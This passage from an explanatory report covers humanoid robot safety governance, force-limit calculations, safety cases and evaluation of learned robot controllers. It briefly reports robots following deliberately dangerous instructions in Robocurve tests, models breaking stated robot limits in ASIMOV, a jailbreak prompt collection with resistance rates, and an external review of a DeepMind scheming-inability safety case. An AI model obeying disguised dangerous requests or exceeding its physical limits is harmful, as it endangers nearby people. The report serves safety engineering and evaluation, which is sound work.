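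Figure announced a Center for the Advancement of Humanoid Safety in 2025, with Gruendel in charge. The center was to test the robots' stability, navigation and detection of people, according to Digital Watch's *Figure AI tackles workplace safety for robots*. heise's *Figure AI establishes center for the safety of humanoid robots* reports that the company also planned quarterly updates. Testing robots and publishing results would not by itself give the center authority to stop a release. Figure dismissed Gruendel that September and does not appear to have said who now has that authority.

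Agility has been a listed company since 5 November 2026, according to *Agility Robotics becomes first public pure-play humanoid robot maker* (Rojas, 2026). American listing and disclosure rules require listed companies to have independent directors and an audit committee and to disclose the board's role in overseeing risk, but they do not require a safety committee.

Agility Robotics has advertised for a *Staff Technical Program Manager, NPI* to own the "end-to-end governance" of hardware from concept to production. This suggests that Agility wants a defined release process. But a programme manager's usual job is to get the product finished, so the post is no substitute for a safety lead who can refuse a release. No humanoid maker appears to have published who its head of safety reports to, who must sign off a release or what a board safety committee is responsible for.

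Some large AI companies have made more specific promises. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of them. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to have the team and auditor in place by 31 December 2026 and to aim to hold the first committee meeting by 31 January 2027.

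No humanoid start-up was among the signatories that met officials in early December. Elon Musk signed for xAI, but Tesla, which makes Optimus, is not a signatory. The accord covers frontier AI models and risks such as cyberattacks and chemical threats, so a company could comply fully without having any rule about who may stand beside a robot. A humanoid maker could still copy the four layers, though its auditor would need different skills. Yang and colleagues say that physical safety and hardware auditing have no counterpart in the governance of digital AI.

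### What a small company can afford

A start-up with 50 employees can fairly object that it can't pay for separate safety departments, since ten safety staff would be a fifth of its workforce. What it can afford is separate authority, which mostly costs some managers' time and an occasional delay. Money isn't always the obstacle, either, as ATG had more than 1,000 people and still no dedicated safety manager. A minimum version at each size might look like this:

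| | About 50 people | About 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | One full-time lead for workers and product, plus an outside specialist for a few days a month | Separate worker and product teams under one head, perhaps 20 to 30 people in all |
| Reporting line | To the chief executive, with the right to call an independent director | To the chief executive and a board committee, which must approve any dismissal |
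| Release | Engineering and safety leads both sign, and the specialist reviews any first use near the public | A standing review group that includes safety engineers who did not work on the design |
| Stopping a test | Anyone may stop it, and the safety lead or a named deputy agrees the restart | The same, with a safety officer on every test shift |
| Overruling safety advice | The chief executive sends written reasons to the independent director | The chief executive sends written reasons to the board committee |
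| Raising concerns | Directly to the independent director | Through an outside service, with unresolved cases going to the committee |
| Outside check | The specialist reviews the risk assessment | A yearly audit by a firm that reports to the committee |

In the smaller version, the safety lead may end up checking their own risk assessment, and the specialist depends on the company for fees. These weaknesses are tolerable while a few robots run in one building among trained staff, but much harder to accept once robots work in shops or homes, even if the company still has only 50 employees. The company should therefore base its move towards the larger version on who is exposed to the robots, not on headcount. It should start early, because ATG expected to spend four to five years building its full system.

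## The written record, from hazard analysis to safety case

The people who sign a release have rarely run the tests themselves, so they rely on documents. A reviewer should be able to pick any hazard and trace what the company did about it through those documents. The example here is a hypothetical warehouse humanoid whose moving hand strikes a person's chest. The robot picks items of up to 1 kg from shelves and can swing its hand at 3 metres per second.

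### The hazard log and the risk estimate

The hazard log is a running list of the ways the robot could hurt someone. A useful entry names the task, the person and how they come into contact: "While the robot reaches for an item, a picker steps in from the side and the hand hits their chest." "Arm impact" is too vague. The added detail tends to bring up related hazards, since the same swing could hit a crouching picker in the face or pin someone against the rack. A hazard left out of the log will probably be missing from every later document too, and the robot can then pass all its planned tests without anyone having examined that hazard.

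The team then estimates each risk, following ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery risk assessment. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual for the agency's inspectors, describes a common method for robots, in which the team rates how bad the injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. These ratings give a risk level, which determines how reliable the safety functions must be.

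The chest strike rates high on all three. It could cause a serious injury, pickers pass the robot all day, and the hand covers half a metre in 0.17 seconds, less time than most people need to react. Without a written estimate, the company can't explain why it dealt with this hazard before others, or why it chose a cheap sensor over a more reliable one.

OSHA recommends that every member of the team sign the assessment. It also recommends a separate assessment for each application, even when the robots are identical, because one robot may stand beside a wall and another beside a walkway.

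### How hard the hand may hit

ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work alongside people, set limits on contact force and pressure for each region of the body. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) reports that ISO 10218-2:2025, the current standard for industrial robot applications, adopted these limits unchanged. One of the two main sources for the limits is a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until the participants felt pain.

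Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, reproduce the values for each body region. The chest has an effective mass of 40 kg, a stiffness of 25 N/mm and a force limit of 140 N for sustained pressure. The limit doubles to 280 N for a blow that lasts less than half a second and leaves the person free to recoil.

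The robot also has an effective mass, estimated in the specification as the load plus half the mass of the moving parts. For an arm with 8 kg of moving parts and a 1 kg item in its hand, the estimate is 5 kg.

The model treats the hand and the chest as two masses with a spring between them, the spring being the soft tissue. After contact the hand slows down and the chest speeds up until they move together, and at that moment the tissue is squeezed hardest. The two masses combine into a single "reduced mass":

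m = 1 / (1/m_H + 1/m_R) = 1 / (1/40 + 1/5) ≈ 4.44 kg

The energy that goes into the squeeze, ½mv², equals the energy stored in the spring, F²/2k. Solving for the force gives:

F = v × √(m × k) = v × √(4.44 kg × 25,000 N/m) ≈ v × 333

With a limit of 280 N, the hand may move at up to 280/333, or about 0.84 metres per second. At its full speed of 3 metres per second, it would hit with about 1,000 N, about 3.6 times the limit.

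The 1,000 N figure shows that the robot is far over the limit, but not whether it would break a rib. The limits mark roughly where pain begins. At 1,000 N the modelled chest compresses by 4 cm, and there is little reason to trust a simple spring model at that depth.

The robot's effective mass is the least certain input. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) describes the resulting speed limits as severely conservative, partly because the half-mass rule often overestimates that mass. Zanella and colleagues also found that, for a common research arm, the rule gave a speed limit for chest contact that was on average 43% lower than a calculation from the arm's actual pose and direction. But they warn that in some poses the rule underestimates the mass, which makes the permitted speed too high. A humanoid may also step forward as it reaches, which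 adds some of its body's mass to the impact. Counting half of an average humanoid's 66 kg, or 33 kg, would cut the permitted speed to 0.42 metres per second.

If the picker has their back against a rack, they can't recoil, so their effective mass is practically infinite. The limit returns to 140 N, and the permitted speed falls to 0.40 metres per second. Zanella and colleagues point out that the specification lowers the force limit in this case but leaves the person's mass unchanged, so it may understate the risk.

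The specification's definitions also conflict. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, show that a short blow to a trapped body part fits neither of its two kinds of contact, so assessors can choose which kind to apply. For a trapped hand and the same 5 kg robot, the tabulated values allow 1.4 metres per second on one reading and 0.46 on the other. A risk assessment that gives only the final speed doesn't show which reading the assessor chose.

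Pressure has a separate limit, which a fingertip or the corner of a box in the robot's hand can exceed at a force well below 280 N.

For the head, the table gives limits of 130 N for the skull and 65 N for the face, and neither doubles for a short blow. The formula gives a speed of 0.16 metres per second for the face, but this is not a permitted speed. According to OSHA, the American version of the specification calls for contact with the face, temples and throat to be prevented or avoided. Slowing the hand therefore does not solve the problem for the head, as it does for the chest. This is awkward for a humanoid, whose hands often work at the height of a crouching adult's face.

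The limits may also change. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft report on contact with machines in general, sets much lower limits of 120 N for an impact that happens to the same person at most once a day and 44 N for more frequent ones. These would limit the warehouse robot's speed to 0.36 and 0.13 metres per second, respectively. The draft went back to its committee in February 2026. The existing limits also don't cover everyone. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the part of the standard that deals with the robot itself, excludes household products, and a test on healthy adults is a poor basis for setting contact limits for children.

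### From a number to a requirement

The team can now write a requirement: "Whenever a person is within 2 metres, neither hand moves faster than 0.7 metres per second." The distance gives the arm 1.25 seconds to slow down when someone approaches at a brisk walk. At the maximum speed, the formula predicts a force of 233 N, which leaves a margin. The team records the hazard's number and the calculation next to the requirement, so that anyone who wants to raise the speed limit can see what it protects against.

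Machinery engineers regard such documents as basic, although Figure's executives allegedly disliked them. One reason engineers value them is that a team that sets a limit after measuring will be tempted to set it just above the result. Another is that several people have to build to the same number. The engineer who writes the arm's control software, the supplier of the person-detecting sensor and the designer of the hand may never meet, and each could make a sensible choice that breaks the others' assumptions.

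The design record describes the measures that meet the requirement. ISO 12100 sets a fixed order of preference for them: remove the hazard by design, then add guards or protective devices, and only then rely on warnings and instructions. For the chest strike, the first step might be a lighter forearm and padded knuckles. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) reports tests of padded robot arms. At one position, allowing for the padding raised the predicted safe speed for a sustained contact from 0.16 to 0.32 metres per second. Predictions that allowed for the padding were generally closer to the measurements on padded robots.

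Padding alone will not reduce the contact force from 1,000 N to 280 N, so the robot also needs a speed limiter that works independently of the software moving the arm. Stopping the arm when it detects contact can't replace the limiter. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) notes that such reactions come too late to reduce the first peak of force much. If the team doesn't record why each measure is there, an engineer trying to save weight a year later may assume the foam on the knuckles is cosmetic and remove it.

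### The test report, the remaining risk and the instructions

The formula only predicts a force, so the team still has to measure it. OSHA describes measuring the force and pressure of each expected contact before the robot leaves the factory and comparing them with the limits. The test report should list the robot and software version tested, the speed of the hand, the pose and the load, and it should include the runs that failed. A second set of tests has to show that the speed limiter still works when something else fails, for example when a box blocks the camera.

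Poor records at one company can prevent checks at another. Kirschner and colleagues needed the masses of the moving parts of four commercial robots but found reliable manufacturer figures for only one.

A long run of successful work cannot replace these tests. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot manipulation, separates formal guarantees, statistical evidence and empirical evidence of safety, and warns against reading task success as any of them. If a robot picks 10,000 items without touching anyone, contact is probably rare, but the record doesn't show how forceful a contact would be.

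The team then has to list the risks that remain. The formula uses the relative speed of the hand and the person, so a picker who walks into a motionless hand at 1.6 metres per second experiences a force of about 530 N, which no speed limit on the arm can prevent. The detector may also miss somebody, and a crouching picker's face may be where the designers expected a chest. An executive who signs for "low residual risk" needs this list to know which risks they are accepting.

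The user instructions give the customer the conditions of use: items of up to 1 kg, aisles wide enough that nobody is pinned, and no crouching in front of a working robot. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that, under ISO 10218-2:2025, customers should receive a handbook that explains the intended use and its limits. A warehouse that never receives the conditions may break them without knowing. But instructions are a weak protection, and OSHA says they should not be the main measure for any risk initially rated medium or higher. If the company relies on a sentence in the handbook to protect the crouching picker, it still has design work to do.

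### Change control

Suppose the customer now wants the robot to carry 10 kg boxes, which the arm can lift easily. The software, padding and speed limit stay the same, but the robot's effective mass rises from 5 to 14 kg. At 0.7 metres per second, this raises the predicted force on the chest from 233 N to 356 N. The robot now exceeds the force limit, although every document still describes it correctly except for one line about the load.

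A change record is meant to catch this by stating what changed and why, which hazards the change affects, which tests the team repeated and who approved the result. The team traces a change's effects mainly through the hazard numbers. Someone who looks up "load" should find the force calculation, and through it the requirement and the test that are no longer valid. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* lists missing or ignored change procedures among the failings of poor safety cultures.

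Software can do part of the job. OSHA suggests comparing checksums, short codes that a computer calculates from the stored safety settings. If the code differs from the one at the last inspection, a setting has changed. A checksum can't show whether the change was safe, and it would not have detected the 10 kg boxes.

### The safety case

A reviewer could check every link for the chest strike and still not know whether the robot is safe to deploy, because it has perhaps a hundred other hazards. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. They stress that developers should start the case at the beginning of design and maintain it until they retire the system. In their example,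 an aircraft engine is safe to use because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not just because the aircraft did not crash during testing.

UL 4600, first published in 2020 and aimed mainly at self-driving vehicles, is the best-known standard built around safety cases for autonomous machines. It lists subjects the case must address but largely leaves the design and the tests to the maker, who has to argue that they are good enough. This approach suits humanoids because there is no standard balance test for them to pass, but it also makes the outcome depend more on whoever judges the argument.

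Many engineers draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) lists its six elements. Goals are claims, strategies explain how a claim breaks down into smaller ones, and solutions are the evidence at the bottom. Context, assumptions and justifications state the conditions under which the rest holds. Part of the case for the warehouse robot might look like this:

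- Goal 1: The robot, with software version 4.2, is acceptably safe to pick items in aisles 1 to 6 of a named warehouse.
  - Context: trained adult staff, dry level floor, items of up to 1 kg, no visitors.
  - Strategy: argue separately for each hazard in the log.
  - Goal 2: A moving hand does not strike a standing picker's chest with more than 280 N.
    - Justification: 280 N is the ISO 10218-2:2025 limit for a brief blow to the chest.
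    - Assumption: the picker is free to move backwards.
    - Goal 2.1: The hands stay at or below 0.7 metres per second whenever a person is within 2 metres. Solution: tests of the speed limiter, including with a blocked camera.
    - Goal 2.2: At that speed, the force on the chest is below 280 N. Solution: the force test report.
  - Goal 3: The hand does not touch a picker's head. Solution: none yet.
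  - Goal 4: The robot does not fall on anyone. Solution: none yet.

The tree makes the gaps easy to see. Goals 3 and 4 have no evidence, so Goal 1 does not yet follow, however good the force tests are. The assumption under Goal 2 also needs checking at the warehouse, because it is false wherever the robot can trap a picker against a rack.

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) uses the same method for SimLingo, a driving system whose model takes in camera images and language. The goals in the safety case come from a hazard analysis, and one branch is an argument that the system rejects unsuitable instructions. A humanoid that takes spoken orders would need a similar branch.

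A defeater is a reason to doubt part of a safety case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a test in which the hand hit with 320 N. An undercutting defeater removes support for the claim without showing that it is false, as when the team learns that its force gauge was out of calibration. The company should decide in advance which findings would suspend the case. UL 4600 encourages this by calling for measurements in service that show whether the claims still hold. For Goal 2.1, the robot could count every time a hand exceeded 0.7 metres per second with a person within 2 metres, and one such event would be enough to reopen the argument.

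### Arguing backwards

The main criticism of safety cases is that the company knows the conclusion before it starts. It wants to ship the robot, so its engineers look for evidence that the robot is safe and stop when they have enough. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes building a safety case as an example of motivated reasoning. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that a case free of this bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce.

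The usual example of a failed safety case is that of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) recounts that Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, had missed the key dangers and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool". Many of those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had been flying for some 30 years. A humanoid maker with thousands of operating hours and no reported injury could easily make the same mistake.

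One response is to have outsiders review the safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of Google DeepMind's argument about the risk from one of its AI systems. Two of the reviewers each examined one branch of the argument, then criticised the other's work. The review found an incomplete top claim, poorly defined terms and unresolved defeaters, which a developer's own staff can repeatedly miss.

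Outside reviewers usually arrive late, however, when changing the design is expensive. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) therefore proposes that developers search for defeaters throughout the work and record them in the case itself. They might also write a countercase, an argument that the top claim is false. For the warehouse robot, one engineer could spend two days making the best case that it will injure a picker within a month. *Defeater Cards* (2026) adds that when a team dismisses a doubt, it should record its reasons and assumptions so that a reviewer can check the reasoning and reopen the question if conditions change. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that the search can become superficial without a method, since much depends on who is looking.

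It is uncertain whether any of this reduces accidents. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins note that nobody has established whether most safety activities are effective or worth their cost. The argument for safety cases rests mainly on their long use in dangerous industries, but the Nimrod came from one of those industries and crashed despite having a safety case. Safety cases still seem worthwhile for humanoids, because a maker can't point to a finished standard and has to explain somewhere why it considers its robot safe. But the records behind a safety case matter more, because a company learns more about its robot from a sound force test than from a polished safety case without one.

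### How much paperwork a prototype needs

Many engineers at start-ups would object that a team that has to revise a 40-page assessment before each test will run fewer tests and learn more slowly, including about what makes the robot dangerous. Documents that no longer match the robot are worse than none if people trust them. The MIT text describes a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and spend little time making it safe.

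The objection holds for much of the paperwork, but it does not justify having none. OSHA cites Swedish and Japanese studies indicating that many robot accidents happen during assembly, installation and testing, when workers first work with the machine and its design errors first appear. The prototype stage is therefore a bad time to have no record of the hazards. To keep assessments from becoming burdensome, OSHA suggests splitting up long ones and leaving out trivial steps such as collecting tools.

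A prototype team needs records that protect the people currently working near the robot, and records that nobody can recreate later, such as raw test data. Most of what customers, inspectors and outside reviewers will want can wait, including much of the technical file that European law requires.

| Record | Prototype, trained staff only | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard log | One line per hazard, updated when the test plan changes | Every hazard linked to its measures and tests |
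| Risk estimate | One page per type of test, signed by those taking part | Full assessment for each task and site |
| Requirements | The few limits that protect staff: speed, distance, stopping | All safety requirements, each with a test |
| Test report | Raw data with date, robot and software version | Formal report on the hardware and software for sale |
| Residual risk | A note agreed by the test lead and the safety lead | A specific list that a named executive accepts |
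| Instructions | A card on the wall: who stands where, how to stop the robot | A handbook with the conditions of use |
| Change record | Automatic log, plus a sentence on any change to a safety limit | Review of affected hazards, with repeated tests |
| Safety case | Half a page on why this test is safe enough and what would end it | Full argument with independent review |

The prototype column for the chest strike would take perhaps an hour to write. The team could keep everyone 3 metres away while the arm has power. When somebody has to work within reach, the team could limit the hand to 0.25 metres per second, the maximum OSHA gives for programming an industrial robot at close quarters. At that speed the formula predicts a force of about 83 N on the chest, well under the chest limit, but about 105 N on the face, which is over the face limit. The card on the wall should therefore also include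 an instruction to keep heads out of the arm's reach.

The team should move to the right-hand column before anyone from outside the laboratory comes near the robot, even for an unpaid trial or an investor demonstration. A visitor has not read the card on the wall and does not know which movements the engineers have learned to avoid.

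## Documenting robots whose behaviour is learned

Every record for the chest strike depends on a rule that one engineer can write and another can test, such as the limit of 0.7 metres per second on the hands. A learned controller has few such rules. Nobody specified how it should reach round a half-open box, or what it should do when a worker's arm is on the shelf. Its training determines what it is likely to do, and its developers mostly find this out by running it.

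A learned model's success rate can vary widely between tasks. In July 2026 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released Gemini Robotics 2, an action model, which turns camera images and instructions into movement. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* gives the model's success rates on Apptronik's humanoid, Apollo. With one type of hand, the robot succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. With another type, it succeeded in 76% of attempts to pick objects off a shelf and 46% of attempts to pick them off the floor. An engineer might guess that screwing in a bulb is harder than unscrewing it, but not by how much. A record of what such a model can do is therefore a list of measurements, which is a poor guide to untested tasks.

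Performance also drops when conditions differ from those in training. For an earlier model, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* gives an average progress score of 0.83 on tasks like those in its training, but 0.54 on tasks that required new movements. Poorer camera images can also reduce performance, even when the task stays the same. Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii* describes tests by Robocurve in which robots exceeded an acceptable level of risk 27% of the time, and 88% of the time once researchers had blurred the images. Some of the instructions were deliberately dangerous (one robot was told to stab the object that was not the bread, which was a baby doll), so these aren't rates for normal work, although dirty lenses can blur images in any warehouse.

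Updates are also harder to check when behaviour is learned. An engineer can compare two versions of hand-written software line by line and see that only the gripper code changed. Retraining can change millions or billions of numbers in a model, and comparing them does not reveal which movements are different. After an update, a robot that packs boxes better might also turn faster towards a passer-by, and the company will learn this only if one of its tests covers it.

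### A simpler controller that can overrule the learned one

Robot makers usually avoid relying on the learned controller for safety. A separate, much simpler program monitors a few quantities, such as joint speed and the distance to the nearest person, and slows or stops the robot when one of them passes a limit. Engineers can specify this program fully and test it by ordinary functional-safety methods. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes an onboard safety computer of this kind in its Digit robot. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card* likewise advises robot makers to combine its model with hardware-specific low-level controllers that prevent collisions and limit force.

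This arrangement also makes updates easier. If the speed limiter works whatever the learned controller commands, the company can retrain the controller every week without measuring the force on a chest again. Another reason to prefer it is that the survey by Kim and colleagues found limited evidence for methods that try to make the action model itself safe, and weak formal guarantees for long tasks involving contact.

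But a controller that measures only speed and distance can't detect what the robot is holding. A robot could bring a cup of hot coffee to a small child at a gentle 0.3 metres per second, with every measurement within its limit, and the child may still be badly burned. It could also stay within its limits while setting a can of solvent on a hot stove. These dangers depend on what the objects are and who is nearby, which roboticists call a matter of semantic safety. Recognising them takes a model with broad knowledge of the world, so part of the robot's safety does depend on the learned software.

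Detecting people is a second weakness. The rule for the warehouse robot applies "whenever a person is within 2 metres", so a sensor has to detect that person. A laser scanner at shin height needs no training, but it can't distinguish a picker from a trolley and may miss an arm that reaches over a shelf. Distinguishing people from racks and boxes at every height usually takes a model trained on images. Agility plans to use an NVIDIA computer inside Digit 5 to detect people. If that detection is learned, the simple controller will be only as reliable as the model that triggers it.

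In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) report that a Google DeepMind reasoning model halted a humanoid when someone came near and let it resume once the area was clear. The model plans the steps of a task and leaves the movement to an action model. A robot maker should not treat this stopping feature as a safety function. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes the same feature in an earlier model as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A stop that protects people has to run on the robot, because commands from a cloud server can arrive late or, if the network fails, not at all. The newest action model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, runs on cloud servers, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, and a hand moving at 3 metres per second travels 60 cm during a delay of a fifth of a second.

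### What to write down

AI developers often document a model in a model card, a short public description of what the model is for, how they trained and tested it, and where it fails. A humanoid maker needs a longer version that covers the model inside a particular robot. The table compares what that version might contain for the warehouse robot's learned software with the contents of *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind's model card for the reasoning model.

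| Record | Example for the warehouse robot | Card for Gemini Robotics ER 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Aisles 1 to 6, trained adults, dry floor, a stated minimum light level, clean lenses | No safety-critical use; discretion in commercial or public settings |
| Training data | Sources and dates, and who is missing from it, such as people in wheelchairs | Gemini 3.5's training data plus unnamed robotics data |
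| Model version | Checksum of the model file, with the versions of the robot's other software | Name, base model and month of publication |
| Known failures | "Missed a person crouching behind a trolley in 3 of 200 trials" | A reference to the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| Test results | Attempts, failures and conditions for each test | A reference to charts in the release post |
| Monitoring plan | What the robot counts in service, and the count that suspends its use | None |
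| Retesting rules | Which tests to repeat after which kind of update | None |

The comparison is a little unfair, because Google DeepMind supplies one component to many robot makers and can't know how bright a particular warehouse is. The entry on known failures is harder to excuse, because Gemini 3.5 Flash is a general-purpose model and a robot maker needs to know where the robotics version misjudges distances or weights.

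The card prohibits use wherever a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or damage to property. Read literally, that excludes most work a humanoid could do near people. In practice, it leaves the robot maker responsible for the safety of the whole machine. Google DeepMind also tells people who want to try its models that it has not tested them on every make of robot and that users are responsible for safe use. A supplier can reasonably decline to vouch for a robot it has never seen, but this means the robot maker has to produce evidence about a model that another company trained.

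Operating conditions are most useful if the robot can check them. For example, it can compare a specified minimum light level with its camera readings and stop when the aisle is too dark, whereas staff on shift would have to judge whether a site has "good lighting". The training record should show gaps in the data. If nearly all the images of people show standing adults, the company has a reason to test the detector on crouching people before the robot works near pickers.

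The monitoring plan covers changes after release. Agility says it wants to measure how well its AI models perform, including whether the system can detect their failures, and to watch deployed robots for unanticipated conditions and model drift, which is a decline in performance as real conditions diverge from the training data. For example, if a warehouse issues its staff with reflective jackets, the detector might start missing people even though the software has not changed. Agility's account gives principles but not the numerical thresholds a useful plan needs, such as how many missed detections in a week would take the robots out of service.

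Rules for retesting are the hardest to get right. Under the release review described earlier, any change that affects movement would need a full review, which includes nearly every retraining. A workable rule is to keep a standard set of test scenarios, add every failure the company has found, and run the whole set in simulation on each new version, with a smaller sample on a real robot. Because simulation differs from reality, the sample on the robot should include the scenarios in which people come closest to it. A change to the person detector should trigger the full set of physical tests, since the speed limiter depends on the detector. The company also has to control when updates arrive. If its robots use a supplier's model over the internet, the contract should let the company stay on a tested version until it has tested the next one.

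### The unfinished specification for AI in safety functions

None of these records has an agreed pass mark. The nearest thing to a common method is a series of documents from ISO and its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, distinguishes three ways in which AI and safety functions meet:

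- AI works inside the safety function, as a learned person detector does.
- A conventional safety function guards a machine that AI controls, as the speed limiter does.
- Engineers use AI to design or develop a safety function, for instance to generate test scenarios for the limiter.

A humanoid may involve all three, and the first needs the most new evidence. A learned detector, like a balance function, can fail even when all its parts work, so engineers can't calculate its reliability from the failure rates of those parts.

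A technical report sets no requirements, so ISO and IEC are preparing a technical specification on the same subject, TS 22440, in three parts: requirements, guidance and examples of application. The guidance covers the same three uses, with specific details on machine learning and some general advice on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. The committee registered the requirements part as a project in May 2024. The comment period for the committee draft of the examples part closed on 11 April 2026, and a draft at that stage normally needs another vote before publication. None of the parts appears to have been published by early December 2026.

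Until then, a company that puts a learned detector in a safety function has to agree with its assessor on what counts as enough evidence. Agility is contributing to the specification, which gives it early knowledge of the likely requirements and some influence over them. The finished specification should make assessments more consistent, but each maker will still have to measure how often its detector misses people.

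### What ASIMOV measures

Google DeepMind publishes more about safety testing than its model card suggests. Its main tool is ASIMOV, a set of tests of whether AI models understand physical danger. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail the second version, which has three parts.

The first consists of 319 short text scenes that an AI model wrote from American emergency department records. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model under test must choose the most likely injury and its severity, then judge whether a proposed action, such as telling the grandmother, would reduce the risk. Five people answered the same questions to establish the correct answers. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, the leading models in September 2025, identified the injury correctly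 92.3% of the time on average. They were worse at judging actions, with the best scoring 74%.

The second part uses 287 AI-generated video clips in which a safe situation turns dangerous. The model has to mark the last moment when a humanoid could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by an average of 0.75 seconds, long enough for a person walking briskly to cover 1.2 metres.

In the third part, the model receives a picture and a description of a robot's limits, for example that it can lift 10 kg with each arm and nothing over 20 kg. It must then point to the objects the robot may pick up, and pointing to even one forbidden object counts as a violation. The models broke the stated limits in 38.6% to 75% of the 164 cases, most often by misjudging what the gripper could hold. Models that could recognise a poisoning risk nine times out of ten were much less reliable at keeping within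 a robot's physical limits.

Smaller and faster models generally did worse, which matters because a robot often has to run its model on board. All the models improved when they had longer to reason, but a robot may not have that time when somebody is walking towards it.

These scores are more than a year old, and newer models do better. Hansen and Xu report significant gains for Gemini Robotics ER 2 in following safety instructions and detecting people, though they show the scores only in a chart. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes another test, ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe actions, correctly predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when it is unsure. Eide and Holt consider that test necessary but insufficient, because it does not certify a whole robot or determine what that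 robot may do at a particular site.

The same limitation applies to all of ASIMOV. A good score suggests that a model would recognise the danger to a crouching picker, but a buyer also needs to know whether the specific robot, with its own camera, would stop its hand in time. Google DeepMind also generated the test material with its own Gemini, image and video models, which may favour Gemini over its competitors. Since the tests are public, later models may have been trained on them.

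### The scores for Gemini Robotics 2.5

The November 2026 release came with several new figures. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports a 96% success rate for Apollo 2 in a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, where the robot picked metal brackets out of bins and placed them in trays in the right order. This figure measures the robot's usefulness rather than its safety, and press accounts of the trial don't give the number of attempts. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to nearly 100%, while 960 successes in 1,000 attempts would put it between about 95% and 97%.

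The new model can adjust its movements mid-task to avoid hazards, which raised the rate of safe task completion by 33% near obstacles and 43% near people, according to IT之家's *谷歌最强 VLA 机器人模型*. How safe that makes the robot depends on the starting rate. If the 43% is a relative increase, it could take the rate from 40% to 57% or from 65% to 93%, and even at 93% the robot would fail to complete the task safely about one time in 14.

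Google DeepMind also released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a collection of prompts that disguise dangerous requests as harmless ones. Infobae and IT之家 report that Gemini 4 Argon, the language model that oversees the robot's decisions, resisted 99.5% of attacks, against 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2. UA.News, summarising an Ars Technica article, gives 98.8% and 73.5%, and says the collection has 1,500 prompts. The two pairs of figures may come from different scoring methods or different subsets of the prompts. Across all 1,500 prompts, a rate of 99.5% would mean about 8 successful attacks, and 98.8% would mean 18. Both pairs show a large improvement, but a maker would need to find out what a figure measured before citing it in a safety case.

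Agility's published account has almost the opposite strengths. It describes the safety hardware around the learned software and the barriers around the robot, but gives no scores for the AI. A customer considering a humanoid would want both kinds of information.

### What 65,000 hours can prove

Companies often offer experience in the field in place of test scores. Suppose that Digit's 65,000 hours of operation contained no dangerous failure at all. If such failures happen at random at a steady rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is:

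P = e^(−rT)

The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, that rate is close to 3/T, a result statisticians call the rule of three:

r = 3 / 65,000 ≈ 0.000046 per hour, or 4.6 per 100,000 hours

This is a 95% upper bound, so the true rate may be far lower, but the record alone can't rule out a rate of 4.6 dangerous failures per 100,000 hours. At that rate, a fleet of 100 robots that each work 4,000 hours a year would have about 18 dangerous failures a year. A single failure in the 65,000 hours would have raised the bound to about 7.3 per 100,000.

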